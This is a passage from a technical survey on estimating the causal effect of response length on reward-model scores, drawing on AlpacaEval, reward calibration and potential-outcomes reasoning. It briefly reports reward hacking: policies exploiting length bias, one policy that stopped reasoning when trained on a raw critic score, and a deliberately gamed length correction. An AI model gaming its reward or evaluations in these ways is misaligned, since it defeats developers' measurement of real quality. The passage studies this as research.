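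Changes to the reinforcement learning itself, such as penalizing length or leaving long outputs out of the updates, also shortened the answers. But whenever training succeeded, the answers were still longer than the starting model's and earned less reward than the standard policy's. In a side experiment, the scores of a reward model trained to judge harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, perhaps because refusing a harmful request takes few words.

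The correlations and the band comparison are observational, since they only score what the policies happened to write. The length-only reward, the balanced datasets and the changes to reinforcement learning are experiments in which the researchers altered one component of the training pipeline, trained again and examined the new policy or reward model. Nobody changed the length of a particular response and rescored it with the same reward model. So these results may strongly suggest that length affects reward, but they don't measure how changing a given response's length would affect its reward.

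### Adjusting for length with a regression

Analysts who can't run an experiment often use statistical adjustment, which means modeling how an outcome depends on several factors at once, then computing what it would be with one of them held constant. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a language model acts as judge. For each instruction, the judge compares a model's answer with that of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

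The original win rate was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

Their correction predicts the judge's verdict with a logistic regression that has three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

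Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The model term measures how good $m$ is overall. The length term depends on how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and $\tanh$ flattens out so that very large differences count little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction, which Dubois and colleagues estimate jointly from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the other coefficients separately for each model.

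The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of winning across all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model has a model term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answer to an instruction of average difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $\tanh(1)\approx 0.76$, so the predicted probability of winning is $\sigma(0.26)$, or 57%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%.

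After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% as the instructions went from concise to detailed. Across several models, the variation caused by such instructions fell from 25% to 10% of the win rate. The ranking of models also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on users' votes. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, over 38 models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07), and users' votes may also favor long answers.

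### What the adjusted win rate estimates

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The cause here is which model wrote the answer. It affects the verdict indirectly through length, because some models write more and the judge favors longer answers, and directly through everything else about the answer. The length-controlled win rate estimates the direct effect, which is how a model would compare with the baseline if their answers were equally long.

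The coefficient $\phi_m$ equals the effect of length on the judge only if, among one model's answers to equally difficult instructions, nothing else that affects the judge's preference varies with length. But a model may write more on subjects where it has more correct information to give. Its longer answers would then win partly because of that information, $\phi_m$ would include that advantage, and setting the length term to zero would remove a deserved part of the model's score.

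Dubois and colleagues show that length correction can be gamed. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. An unprotected length correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness when the real cause was missing content. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small, so that the model term explains as much as possible first, reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

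The regression also needs overlap. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that an analyst has to observe both long and short answers from a model to learn how length affects its win rate. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, the win rate at equal length is extrapolated from the formula, with no data near that point.

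If a model's answers are all between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the $\tanh$ function gives values between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is almost the same for every answer. Adding 1 to $\phi_m$ and subtracting 1 from $\theta_m$ would then hardly change the fit, just as only the sum of the two weights mattered in the earlier example with completeness and length. Because $\phi_m$ is penalized, the fit would attribute the shared effect to the model term, and a win rate that really came from length would remain after the correction.

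D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in one of their own experiments. After they trained a model on a stronger model's answers, it wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than before. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high given its score on another benchmark, which compares answers with known solutions. They didn't test this explanation. They propose prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths. However, answers written under an instruction to be brief may differ from ordinary ones in more than length.

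AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still uses the length-controlled win rate, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which examines how stable the verdicts of language-model judges are. The paper used two length adjustments to recheck claims that one model beats another. One was a logistic regression for each model, and the other kept only prompts on which the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. In at least one case, the order of the models depended on the judge and the method. Matching by length avoids extrapolation, but the prompts on which a wordy model gives short answers may differ from the rest.

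### Subtracting a length trend from the scores

The AlpacaEval regression requires the identity of the model behind each answer, which a developer scoring responses during training can't use in the same way. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that needs only scores and lengths. It assumes that a reward model's score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on length alone:

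$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(\ell(y))$$

An analyst can estimate the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of all responses of about that length. A more refined version uses LOWESS, a standard smoothing method that fits a line around each length, giving more weight to responses close to that length and less to outliers. The analyst then subtracts the fitted curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. This requires no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

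On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models. The best variant, which applied a length penalty before the smoothing, raised the models' benchmark scores by an average of 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for four combinations of language model and reward model. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncorrected scores. But that measure also removes a length trend, so it would favor a policy trained this way even if some of the lost length had been useful.

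The correlation is near zero because subtracting a fitted trend removes the trend. Treating the remainder as the true reward relies on Huang and colleagues' explicit assumption that, on average, the lengths of two responses do not indicate which is truly better. For example, a reward model that responds only to completeness might give complete answers, which average 150 words, a score of 4 and incomplete ones, which average 50 words, a score of 2. The fitted trend would rise by 2 points per hundred words, and subtracting it would give both groups the same average score, even though the original difference was correct.

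*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that length penalties and LOWESS calibration often lowered accuracy on benchmark pairs where the longer response is the better one and raised it on the others. The average gain on a benchmark therefore depends partly on the proportion of each kind of pair.

Pooling responses to different prompts can also hide correlations between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied the LOWESS correction to one older and four recent reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation across all responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037, much as Huang and colleagues had found. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger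 in size than before. On grade-school mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlations of all five models were positive after the correction, and those of the four recent models had grown.

The six answers from the start of this section show how this can happen. A straight line fitted to all six rises by about 0.025 points per token, and subtracting that line from the scores brings the pooled correlation to zero. But on each prompt, the shorter answer already scored 1 point higher than the next longer one, and the subtraction widens that gap to 1.5 points. Best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would favor short answers more strongly after the correction. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores for best-of-N sampling, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval improved for two reward models and worsened for two others. On the mathematics problems,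 one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

Recent reward models may not have the bias toward longer responses that such corrections assume. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model make correct mathematics answers wordier. This made an older reward model more likely to score the correct answer above a wrong one, but made several newer models less likely to, sometimes enough that the correct answer no longer scored higher. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

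The latest version of trend subtraction is meant to remove the effect of length while keeping differences in quality. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic as the reward, which is a network trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. Longer solutions were more often wrong, so part of the fall in score with length was legitimate. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, length and score still had a correlation of −0.43. Li and colleagues used 512 examples to estimate the length trend separately for correct and incorrect solutions, and subtracted only the trend within each group. They then converted the adjusted score to pass or fail, so that the policy could gain nothing by raising a score that already passed.

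This relaxes the assumption that quality and length are unrelated, but it requires knowing which answers are correct. Li and colleagues go too far when they call the whole remaining trend a bias. Suppose 80% of short solutions and 40% of long ones are correct, and a critic can detect only length. Its best predictions are 0.8 for short solutions and 0.4 for long ones. Among correct solutions, the long ones still get lower scores, although the predictions are as accurate as they can be given only length. The trend is still dangerous in a reward. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning altogether.

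### Confounders that nobody listed

Regressions, length bands and fitted trends can only account for attributes that the analyst has measured. Suppose an analyst regresses reward on length and a list of other attributes, but leaves out one attribute $u$ that also affects the score. If all the relationships are linear, the estimated coefficient on length approaches

$$\beta_\ell+\beta_u\,\delta_u$$

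where $\beta_\ell$ is the true effect of length, $\beta_u$ is the effect of the missing attribute, and $\delta_u$ is how much that attribute rises with length among responses that are alike on everything listed.

Suppose that an extra hundred words lower the score by 0.5 points with the number of relevant facts held fixed, that each relevant fact raises it by 2, and that answers a hundred words longer contain 1.5 more relevant facts on average. An analyst who didn't count facts would estimate that a hundred words add $-0.5+2\times1.5=2.5$ points. This estimate of the effect of length has the wrong sign, and collecting a million more responses would make it more precise without correcting the sign.

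The analyst could add the number of facts to the list of controls. But longer answers may also have more examples, clearer explanations or more caveats, and the analyst can't tell from the scores when the list is complete. A longer list also makes overlap harder to achieve, because ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations and the data would need both long and short responses for each. Length also affects the score through some of the candidate attributes, such as the amount of information, so controlling for them changes which effect is being estimated. Lamparth and colleagues describe trend subtraction as associational because it removes whatever part of the score correlates with length in the test data, whether or not length is the cause.

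An analyst could work without the list by comparing a response with a longer or shorter version of it. Datasets of ordinary answers almost never contain such pairs, but a reward model can score any text, so the analyst can create the second version.

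## The causal effect of an attribute on the reward

The causal effect of length on a response's reward is the score of its long version minus the score of its short version, with everything else about the response unchanged.

Reber and colleagues write this in the notation of potential outcomes, the framework used earlier for the labels a labeler could have given. $W$ is 1 if a response has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. A dataset contains only one of the two versions. The other is the counterfactual response, and statisticians call its absence the fundamental problem of causal inference.

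Both versions answer the same prompt, so the prompt's arbitrary offset cancels, as it need not in the naive estimate.

### Three averages

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all the prompts and responses under study:

$$\mathrm{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) takes the same mean only over responses that already have the attribute. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) takes it only over those that lack it:

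$$\mathrm{ATT}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=1\big]$$

$$\mathrm{ATU}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=0\big]$$

A hypothetical reward model responds to only two attributes, content and length. Good content adds 3 points. Being long adds 1 point if the content is good and subtracts 0.5 points if it is poor. The dataset has 100 long responses, 80 of them with good content, and 100 short ones, 30 of them with good content.

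| | Good content | Poor content |
|---|---|---|
| Score of long version | 4 | −0.5 |
| Score of short version | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of length | +1 | −0.5 |
| Number of long responses | 80 | 20 |
| Number of short responses | 30 | 70 |

The three averages are

$$\mathrm{ATT}=0.8(1)+0.2(-0.5)=0.7$$

$$\mathrm{ATU}=0.3(1)+0.7(-0.5)=-0.05$$

$$\mathrm{ATE}=\tfrac{100}{200}(0.7)+\tfrac{100}{200}(-0.05)=0.325$$

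The ATT measures how much length contributes to the scores of the long responses. If someone shortened all of them and kept their content, their average score would fall by 0.7 points. The ATU is more useful to a developer who worries that padding will raise scores. If someone lengthened every short response and kept its content, the average would fall by 0.05 points, so indiscriminate padding would not raise scores on average here. The ATE compares a dataset in which every response is long with one in which every response is short. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) recommends the ATE to decision-makers who are considering a treatment for everyone, and notes that the ATE and ATT are equal if the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

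Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect these averages to agree for a reward model, since human preferences are often asymmetric too. The ATE also depends on the dataset. With 150 long responses and 50 short ones, and the share of good content in each group unchanged, the ATE would be 0.51 instead of 0.325 for the same reward model.

### Where the naive estimate goes wrong

The long responses average $0.8(4)+0.2(-0.5)=3.1$ points and the short ones average $0.3(3)=0.9$, so the naive estimate is 2.2. That is more than three times the ATT and nearly seven times the ATE. To find the source of the excess, we can add and subtract the average score that the long responses would have if they were short, which is $0.8(3)=2.4$:

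$$\underbrace{3.1-0.9}_{\text{naive estimate, }2.2}=\underbrace{(3.1-2.4)}_{\text{ATT, }0.7}+\underbrace{(2.4-0.9)}_{\text{confounding, }1.5}$$

The same step works for any attribute:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}\;\to\;\mathrm{ATT}+\Big(\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0))\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0))\mid W=0]\Big)$$

The term in large brackets is how much higher the long responses would score, on average, than the short ones if every response were short. Here the difference is 1.5 points, because good content is worth 3 points and is 50 percentage points more common among the long responses. The naive estimate would therefore be 1.5 even if the reward model ignored length.

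### Averages that hide opposite effects

Extra length would change the reward of every short response, raising it by a full point for 30 of them and lowering it by half a point for the other 70. An auditor who found only the ATU of −0.05 might wrongly conclude that length doesn't affect the reward for short responses. If exactly a third of the short responses had good content, the average would be zero.

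*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) recommends conditional average treatment effects for such cases, which are average effects among units that share some measured characteristic. In the example, they are +1 for good content and −0.5 for poor content. Treating an attribute as yes-or-no can also hide a change in the direction of its effect. Extra words might raise the score up to 200 words and lower it after that, and comparing "long" with "short" would combine the two effects. For a treatment that varies in amount, an analyst can instead estimate a response curve, which gives the expected outcome at each level.

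Conditional averages help only if the analyst has measured content. But an analyst with both versions of each response can compute the difference in reward for each pair and look at the distribution. Two clusters, one near +1 and one near −0.5, would be visible even if nobody had labeled the content.

### Effects and single decisions

Another way to explain a reward model is to take one of its decisions and look for a small change that would reverse it. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start from a pair of responses that the reward model has ranked. They use a language model to make the higher-scoring response worse, or the lower-scoring one better, on one of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or verbosity. The new response is a counterfactual explanation if it flips the ranking and a semifactual one if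 it doesn't. In one example, a student asks for exam advice. Making the winning answer vague lowered its score but didn't change the ranking, while making it encourage cheating caused it to lose.

Whether changing an attribute flips a ranking depends on the margin between the two scores as well as the size of the effect. In the worked example, shortening a long response with good content lowers its score from 4 to 3. That reverses the ranking against a rival that scores 3.5 but not against one that scores 2, although the effect of length is 1 point in both cases. Jiang and colleagues combine flips over many pairs into a general measure of a reward model's sensitivity to each attribute. A low flip rate might mean that the attribute has little effect, or that the scores in the original pairs were far apart. Reber and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. Explaining a single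 decision helps us understand a surprising ranking, while the ATE measures an effect in points across a dataset.

### The missing piece is a text

A drug trial can't show how a patient would have fared under the treatment they didn't receive, and studies of human readers have the same problem. Someone who has read the polite version of an email can't then read the rude version as if for the first time, so researchers usually give the versions to different people and compare averages. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that some causal quantities can't generally be estimated from standard experiments, because they would require testing the same people twice.

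A reward model can score any number of texts in any order, and earlier scores don't affect later ones. An analyst therefore needs only both versions of a response to get the exact effect for that response from two queries. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that although neural networks are fully observed and deterministic, the fundamental problem of causal inference remains because nobody observes the counterfactual input, which here is the other version of the response.

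This problem had already arisen with text classifiers. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier that judges the sentiment of political news. The classifier might respond to an article's adjectives or to the politician it is about, and the two are correlated because commentators choose their adjectives partly according to the politician. A direct test would need a version of the article that differs only in the politician. At the time, language models could rarely write one, and writing them by hand was too expensive for large datasets.

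Feder and colleagues changed the classifier's internal representation of the text. They trained the language model BERT further to discard information about the concept whose effect they wanted to measure, while keeping information about a chosen confounder. They estimated the effect as the change in the classifier's output when the altered representation replaced the ordinary one. This method needs no new text, but the researcher has to name the confounders to keep, and it can estimate only the effect of removing a concept.

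For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the missing texts by editing 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit made one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or removed it, and left the rest of the review as it was. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other judgments per text confirmed the intended change in 99% of edits. The edits were often extensive, so changing one aspect of a text and little else may take a lot of rewriting.

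The dataset gives each aspect's effect on people's star ratings and on the ratings a classifier predicts. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects come in the same order in both columns, and Abraham and colleagues consider the columns well aligned. But the classifier responded noticeably more strongly to service and ambiance than people did.

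The human ratings also show how much an average depends on which texts it covers. Going from a negative mention of food to none raised the rating by an average of 1.37 stars, and going from none to a positive mention raised it by another 1.02. For any one review, the two steps must add up to the full change from negative to positive. The averages sum to 2.39 stars, while the average full change was 1.84, because the three averages come from different sets of edited reviews.

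Abraham and colleagues then used the edited reviews to test methods that estimate such effects without using the edits. The best method overall was a simple baseline that found a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and used the classifier's output on it in place of the output on the edited review. Most of the more elaborate methods, including CausaLM, did worse. CausaLM was at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, it didn't use the aspect labels at test time. Still, the result favors comparing real texts over manipulating internal representations. Reber and colleagues continue this work by having a language model write the counterfactual responses.

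### Estimating an effect without the second text

Some researchers estimate the effect of an attribute from existing texts alone. When the readers are human, they have to assume that nothing outside the text affects both the attribute and the outcome. This assumption holds for a reward model once we know the prompt and the response, because the score depends on nothing else. Even so, adjusting for the entire text may not be enough.

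That fails for lack of overlap. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study how politeness in an email affects the time until a reply. The full text of an email determines whether it is polite, so a polite email and a rude one never share the same text. They reduce each text to two predictions, the expected outcome with the attribute and the expected outcome without it, and compare texts for which both predictions match. In the worked example, every response with good content has the predictions 4 and 3, and every response with poor content has −0.5 and 0. Matching on these numbers would separate good content from poor, even though nobody had listed content as an attribute. The predictions are hard to learn because the data never include the score a long response would get if it were short.

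A detailed summary of the text can bring the overlap problem back. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting from the summary whether a text has the attribute. The share of texts whose probability of having it lies between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is then at most $R_b/\alpha$. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest have few or no close comparisons. Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the attribute before they build the summary. In "I loved this book", for instance, they would blank out "loved". This suits attributes that depend on particular words, but it is hard to see how it would work for length, because every word contributes to it.

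### Isolated effects

Any estimate from existing texts depends on what the analyst holds fixed and at what values. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make that choice explicit. They divide a text into focal language, which carries the target attribute, and non-focal language, which is everything else. The isolated causal effect is the average difference between having and lacking the attribute when the non-focal language $c$ follows the same chosen distribution $P^*$ in both cases:

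$$\tau^*=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P^*}\big[Y(1,c)-Y(0,c)\big]$$

Their outcome $Y$ is a reader's reaction, so they also average over readers. For a reward model, $Y$ is simply the score. In the worked example, suppose content is the only non-focal attribute and a share $g$ of the chosen distribution has good content. The isolated effect is then $1.5g-0.5$. Using the distribution of content in the whole dataset ($g=0.55$) gives 0.325, the ATE. Using the distribution among the long responses ($g=0.8$) gives 0.7, the ATT. An analyst could also use, for example, the responses that a policy writes late in training. If 95% of those had good content, the isolated effect would be 0.925.

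Lin and colleagues estimate the effect from existing texts by reweighting them. In the example, only 20 of the 90 responses with poor content are long, so each of those 20 counts $90/20=4.5$ times. Each long response with good content counts $110/80=1.375$ times. Short responses are weighted by the same rule. The reweighted averages are 1.975 for long responses and 1.65 for short ones, and the difference of 0.325 is the correct effect. The full method adds a model that predicts the outcome, and the estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are right.

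In practice an analyst can represent the non-focal language only approximately, and whatever the representation leaves out can bias the estimate. Lin and colleagues measure the risk with two numbers. Fidelity, $\sigma^2$, is the average squared error of the outcome predictions. Overlap, $\nu^2$, is the average squared weight, which becomes large when some kinds of text almost always have the attribute or almost always lack it. Lower is better for both. They limit the bias:

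$$|\text{bias}|\le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

$C_Y$ measures how much the omitted information would improve the predictions, and $C_D$ measures how much it would change the weights. If the analyst in the worked example leaves out content, the estimate is 2.2, $\sigma^2$ is 2.565 and $\nu^2$ is 4. Content would explain all of the remaining variation in the score, so $C_Y=1$, and $C_D$ is 0.59. The limit on the bias is 1.88 points, and the actual bias is $2.2-0.325=1.875$.

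$C_Y$ and $C_D$ can't be calculated when the missing information is actually unavailable. Lin and colleagues therefore report a robustness value, $|\tau|/(\sigma\nu)$, which is how large the product of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ would have to be before the estimate could have the wrong sign. Here it is 0.69, above the true product of 0.59, so the estimate has the right sign even though it is nearly seven times too large. A high robustness value supports a claim that the effect is positive, but it is little help in judging whether the estimated size is right.

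Fidelity and overlap trade off, because a richer representation usually predicts the outcome better but also reveals more about the attribute. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with an artificial outcome. They took the ten categories of words that best predicted how many "helpful" votes a review received, and generated new vote counts from those categories plus noise, so that they knew every true effect. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while adjusting for two to nine of the others, using five subsets of 1,000 reviews. As they added categories, fidelity improved and overlap worsened, but robustness rose overall. With all nine, the estimates were close to the true effects.

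More adjustment did not always help. When the artificial votes depended on the categories in a nonlinear way, the robustness value for internet slang stayed level up to six categories and then fell sharply. The estimate began to move away from the true value, though its confidence interval still contained that value.

A second experiment used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, in five subsets of 1,012 posts. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true effect. Lin and colleagues tried representations ranging from word lists to embeddings, the numerical summaries that language models compute. Almost all the estimates had the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval contained both the true effect and zero, so the experiment can't establish that any representation recovers the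 effect.

These results are a reason for an analyst to have responses rewritten when that is possible, as it is with a reward model. The analyst then has to ask what else the rewrite changed, rather than what the representation left out.

### Total and direct effects

A writer asked to lengthen short responses will probably add information as well as words. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) raises the same issue for texts produced by steering a language model toward a feature, because steering may also change other aspects of the text. The total effect of changing an attribute includes the effects of everything else that changes as a result. A direct effect excludes any part that passes through another variable, such as content.

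Pearl illustrates the difference between direct and total effects with hiring. In a job discrimination ruling, a US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". This question is about a direct effect, so it excludes any influence that sex has on hiring through an applicant's qualifications. Someone who suspects that a reward model rewards length itself is also asking about a direct effect. But a health service needs the total effect to learn what a drug does for a population whose members take aspirin for the headaches the drug causes, because the total effect includes the effect of the aspirin.

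Suppose that, when the writer lengthens the 100 short responses, 28 of the 70 with poor content gain the information they lacked. Those 28 go from 0 to 4 points. The 42 others with poor content go from 0 to −0.5, and the 30 that were already good go from 3 to 4. The total effect is

$$\frac{28(4)+42(-0.5)+30(1)}{100}=1.21$$

Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. The controlled direct effect holds content at one value for every response, so it is +1 if all content is good and −0.5 if all content is poor. The natural direct effect leaves each response with the content it had before lengthening, which gives −0.05, the ATU. The natural indirect effect keeps every response short but gives it the content it would have had after lengthening, for a gain of $0.28(3)=0.84$ points.

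The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.79, which is 0.42 less than the total effect, because the effects of length and content are not additive. Length adds 1.5 points more to a response's reward when the content is good, and the content becomes good in 28 of the 100 responses. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes this gain, which averages 0.42 points over the 100 responses.

An isolated effect is a direct effect averaged over a chosen mix of content. It closely resembles the standardized direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which also draws the other variable from a chosen distribution and has the natural direct effect as a special case. Lin and colleagues use "natural causal effect" to mean the difference between existing texts with and without the attribute when the rest of the text varies as it normally does. This is different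 from the natural direct effect, and it is the naive estimate in the worked example.

| Quantity | What happens to content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causal effect | Differs as it does between the existing long and short responses | 2.2 |
| Total effect on short responses | Improves in 28 of 100 | 1.21 |
| Controlled direct effect, good content | Good in every response | 1 |
| Isolated effect, content of long responses | 80% good | 0.7 |
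| Isolated effect, content of all responses | 55% good | 0.325 |
| Natural direct effect on short responses | Stays as it was, 30% good | −0.05 |
| Controlled direct effect, poor content | Poor in every response | −0.5 |

All seven numbers describe the same reward model. To choose among them, an analyst has to decide which other properties of a response are allowed to change when its length does.

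## What it means to change only the length of a response

Someone asks how to hard-boil an egg, and a chatbot replies, "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." To measure the effect of length on this reply's score, an auditor needs a longer version that is otherwise the same. The reply has 12 words, and each addition in the table doubles its length.

| Manner | The 12 added words | What else changes |
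|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | The reply looks like a copying error |
| Filler | "Great question! Eggs are a wonderful food that so many people love." | The tone is warmer, and half the reply doesn't address the question |
| Example | "For example, if you start at noon, take it out at 12:10." | The timing is easier to follow |
| Extra facts | "Six minutes gives a soft yolk, and older eggs peel more easily." | The reply makes two new claims, which may be useful and could be wrong |

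A restatement, such as "In other words, ten minutes of boiling, followed by a cold bath", would also lengthen the response. It adds no facts, but it may help a reader who misunderstood the first sentence. None of these additions changes only the length, and it is hard to think of one that would, since even blank lines change the layout.

Suppose a reward model gives the original reply 3 points, the repeated one 1.5, the one with filler 2.8, the one with the example 3.2 and the one with extra facts 4. The effect of lengthening the same reply by the same amount is then −1.5, −0.2, +0.2 or +1, depending on what is added. An analyst who requires the information to stay fixed can rule out the extra facts. But repetition and filler both leave the egg instructions unchanged, and their effects still differ by 1.3 points.

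### The argument from well-defined interventions

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years. The title of Hernán (2016), *Does water kill?*, refers to the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which the physician John Snow traced deaths to drinking water. The question is too vague to answer, and Hernán recommends that researchers specify the treatment until "no meaningful vagueness remains". *Versions of Treatment*, Lundberg's (2019) seminar slides on the paper, narrows "water" to fresh water, then to a swig of it, then to a swig from the Broad Street pump between August 31 and September 10. The researcher also has to specify the alternative, such as drinking only from other pumps, and whether people who fall ill get rehydration treatment.

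Applied to reward models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A causal effect compares outcomes under two interventions, so it has a definite value only if the description of each intervention settles everything that matters to the outcome.
2. "Make the response longer" does not settle everything that matters to the score.
3. So "the effect of length on the reward" is incomplete until someone states the manner of lengthening.

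*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook that Hernán co-wrote, supports the first premise with the example of a man called Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he doesn't have one before 50. The question "What would happen if Zeus gained 20 kilograms?" therefore has two answers. Total precision isn't necessary, though. A study of running needn't specify whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference to health.

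VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state this exception formally. The version of a treatment is irrelevant if every version would give each person the same outcome. For length, that means

$$R(x,y_k)=R(x,y_{k'})\quad\text{for all manners of lengthening } k \text{ and } k'$$

where $y_k$ is the response $y$ after someone lengthens it in manner $k$. A reward model that only counted tokens would meet this condition, and "the effect of length" would then need no further detail. The second premise is therefore a claim about a particular reward model, and an auditor can test it by scoring several longer versions of the same responses. Medical researchers can't run this test on a patient, so they have to rely on background knowledge.

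Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the first premise. He defines the effect of obesity by an imagined minimal intervention that sets a person's body composition and leaves everything else as it was, so it doesn't matter how the person came to be obese. He compares this to gas pressure, which nobody can change without changing the gas's volume, temperature or amount. It still makes sense to talk about the effect of tire pressure on how bumpy a road feels. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* adds that if states like obesity can't count as causes, epidemiologists can study only interventions.

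Pearl's defense works for pressure because pressure is a physical quantity in its own right, and the ride depends on it however the air got into the tire. Length, by contrast, is the number of tokens in the sequence a reward model receives, so even an experimenter with unlimited powers couldn't change it while keeping the tokens fixed. The instruction "make it longer" leaves a choice open, as does Pearl's example, "paint the wall red or blue". Pearl says that such instructions give a range of values unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

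One such assumption is a mix of manners. If a share $p_k$ of responses is lengthened in manner $k$, whatever the response, the overall effect is

$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y_k)-R(X,Y)\big]$$

For the egg reply, an equal mix of the four additions gives an average of −0.125 points, while three parts extra facts to one part filler gives +0.70. VanderWeele and Hernan defend such averages with the case of a patient who has to decide on surgery but can't choose the surgeon, and so needs to know the average over surgeons. Similarly, a developer who can't control how a policy will lengthen its answers may want an average over the ways the policy actually lengthens them. The policy's mix may differ from the one an auditor's rewriter uses.

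### How much a rewrite instruction settles

Reber and colleagues cite Hernán's paper and accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable. They reply that researchers can tell a rewriting model in ordinary language which property to change. The instruction "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" is vague, but also asking for additional relevant information or clarification makes the meaning of "helpful" more precise. They recommend reading the rewrites, adjusting the wording and repeating until the target attribute changes as intended.

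This lets another laboratory run the same instruction through the same model and criticize the results. But the instruction for length asks for a longer answer and says to change nothing else. No rewriter can do both, so GPT-4o had to choose how to add the words. In one sample, it added information by explaining a bare list item about the small size of solid-state drives. In another, it changed the style by turning a casual, lower-case remark about video games into polished prose. The double rewrite, covered in the next section, can cancel changes that happen in both directions, such as corrected typos, but it can't remove the effect of information that the rewriter adds when lengthening and deletes when shortening.

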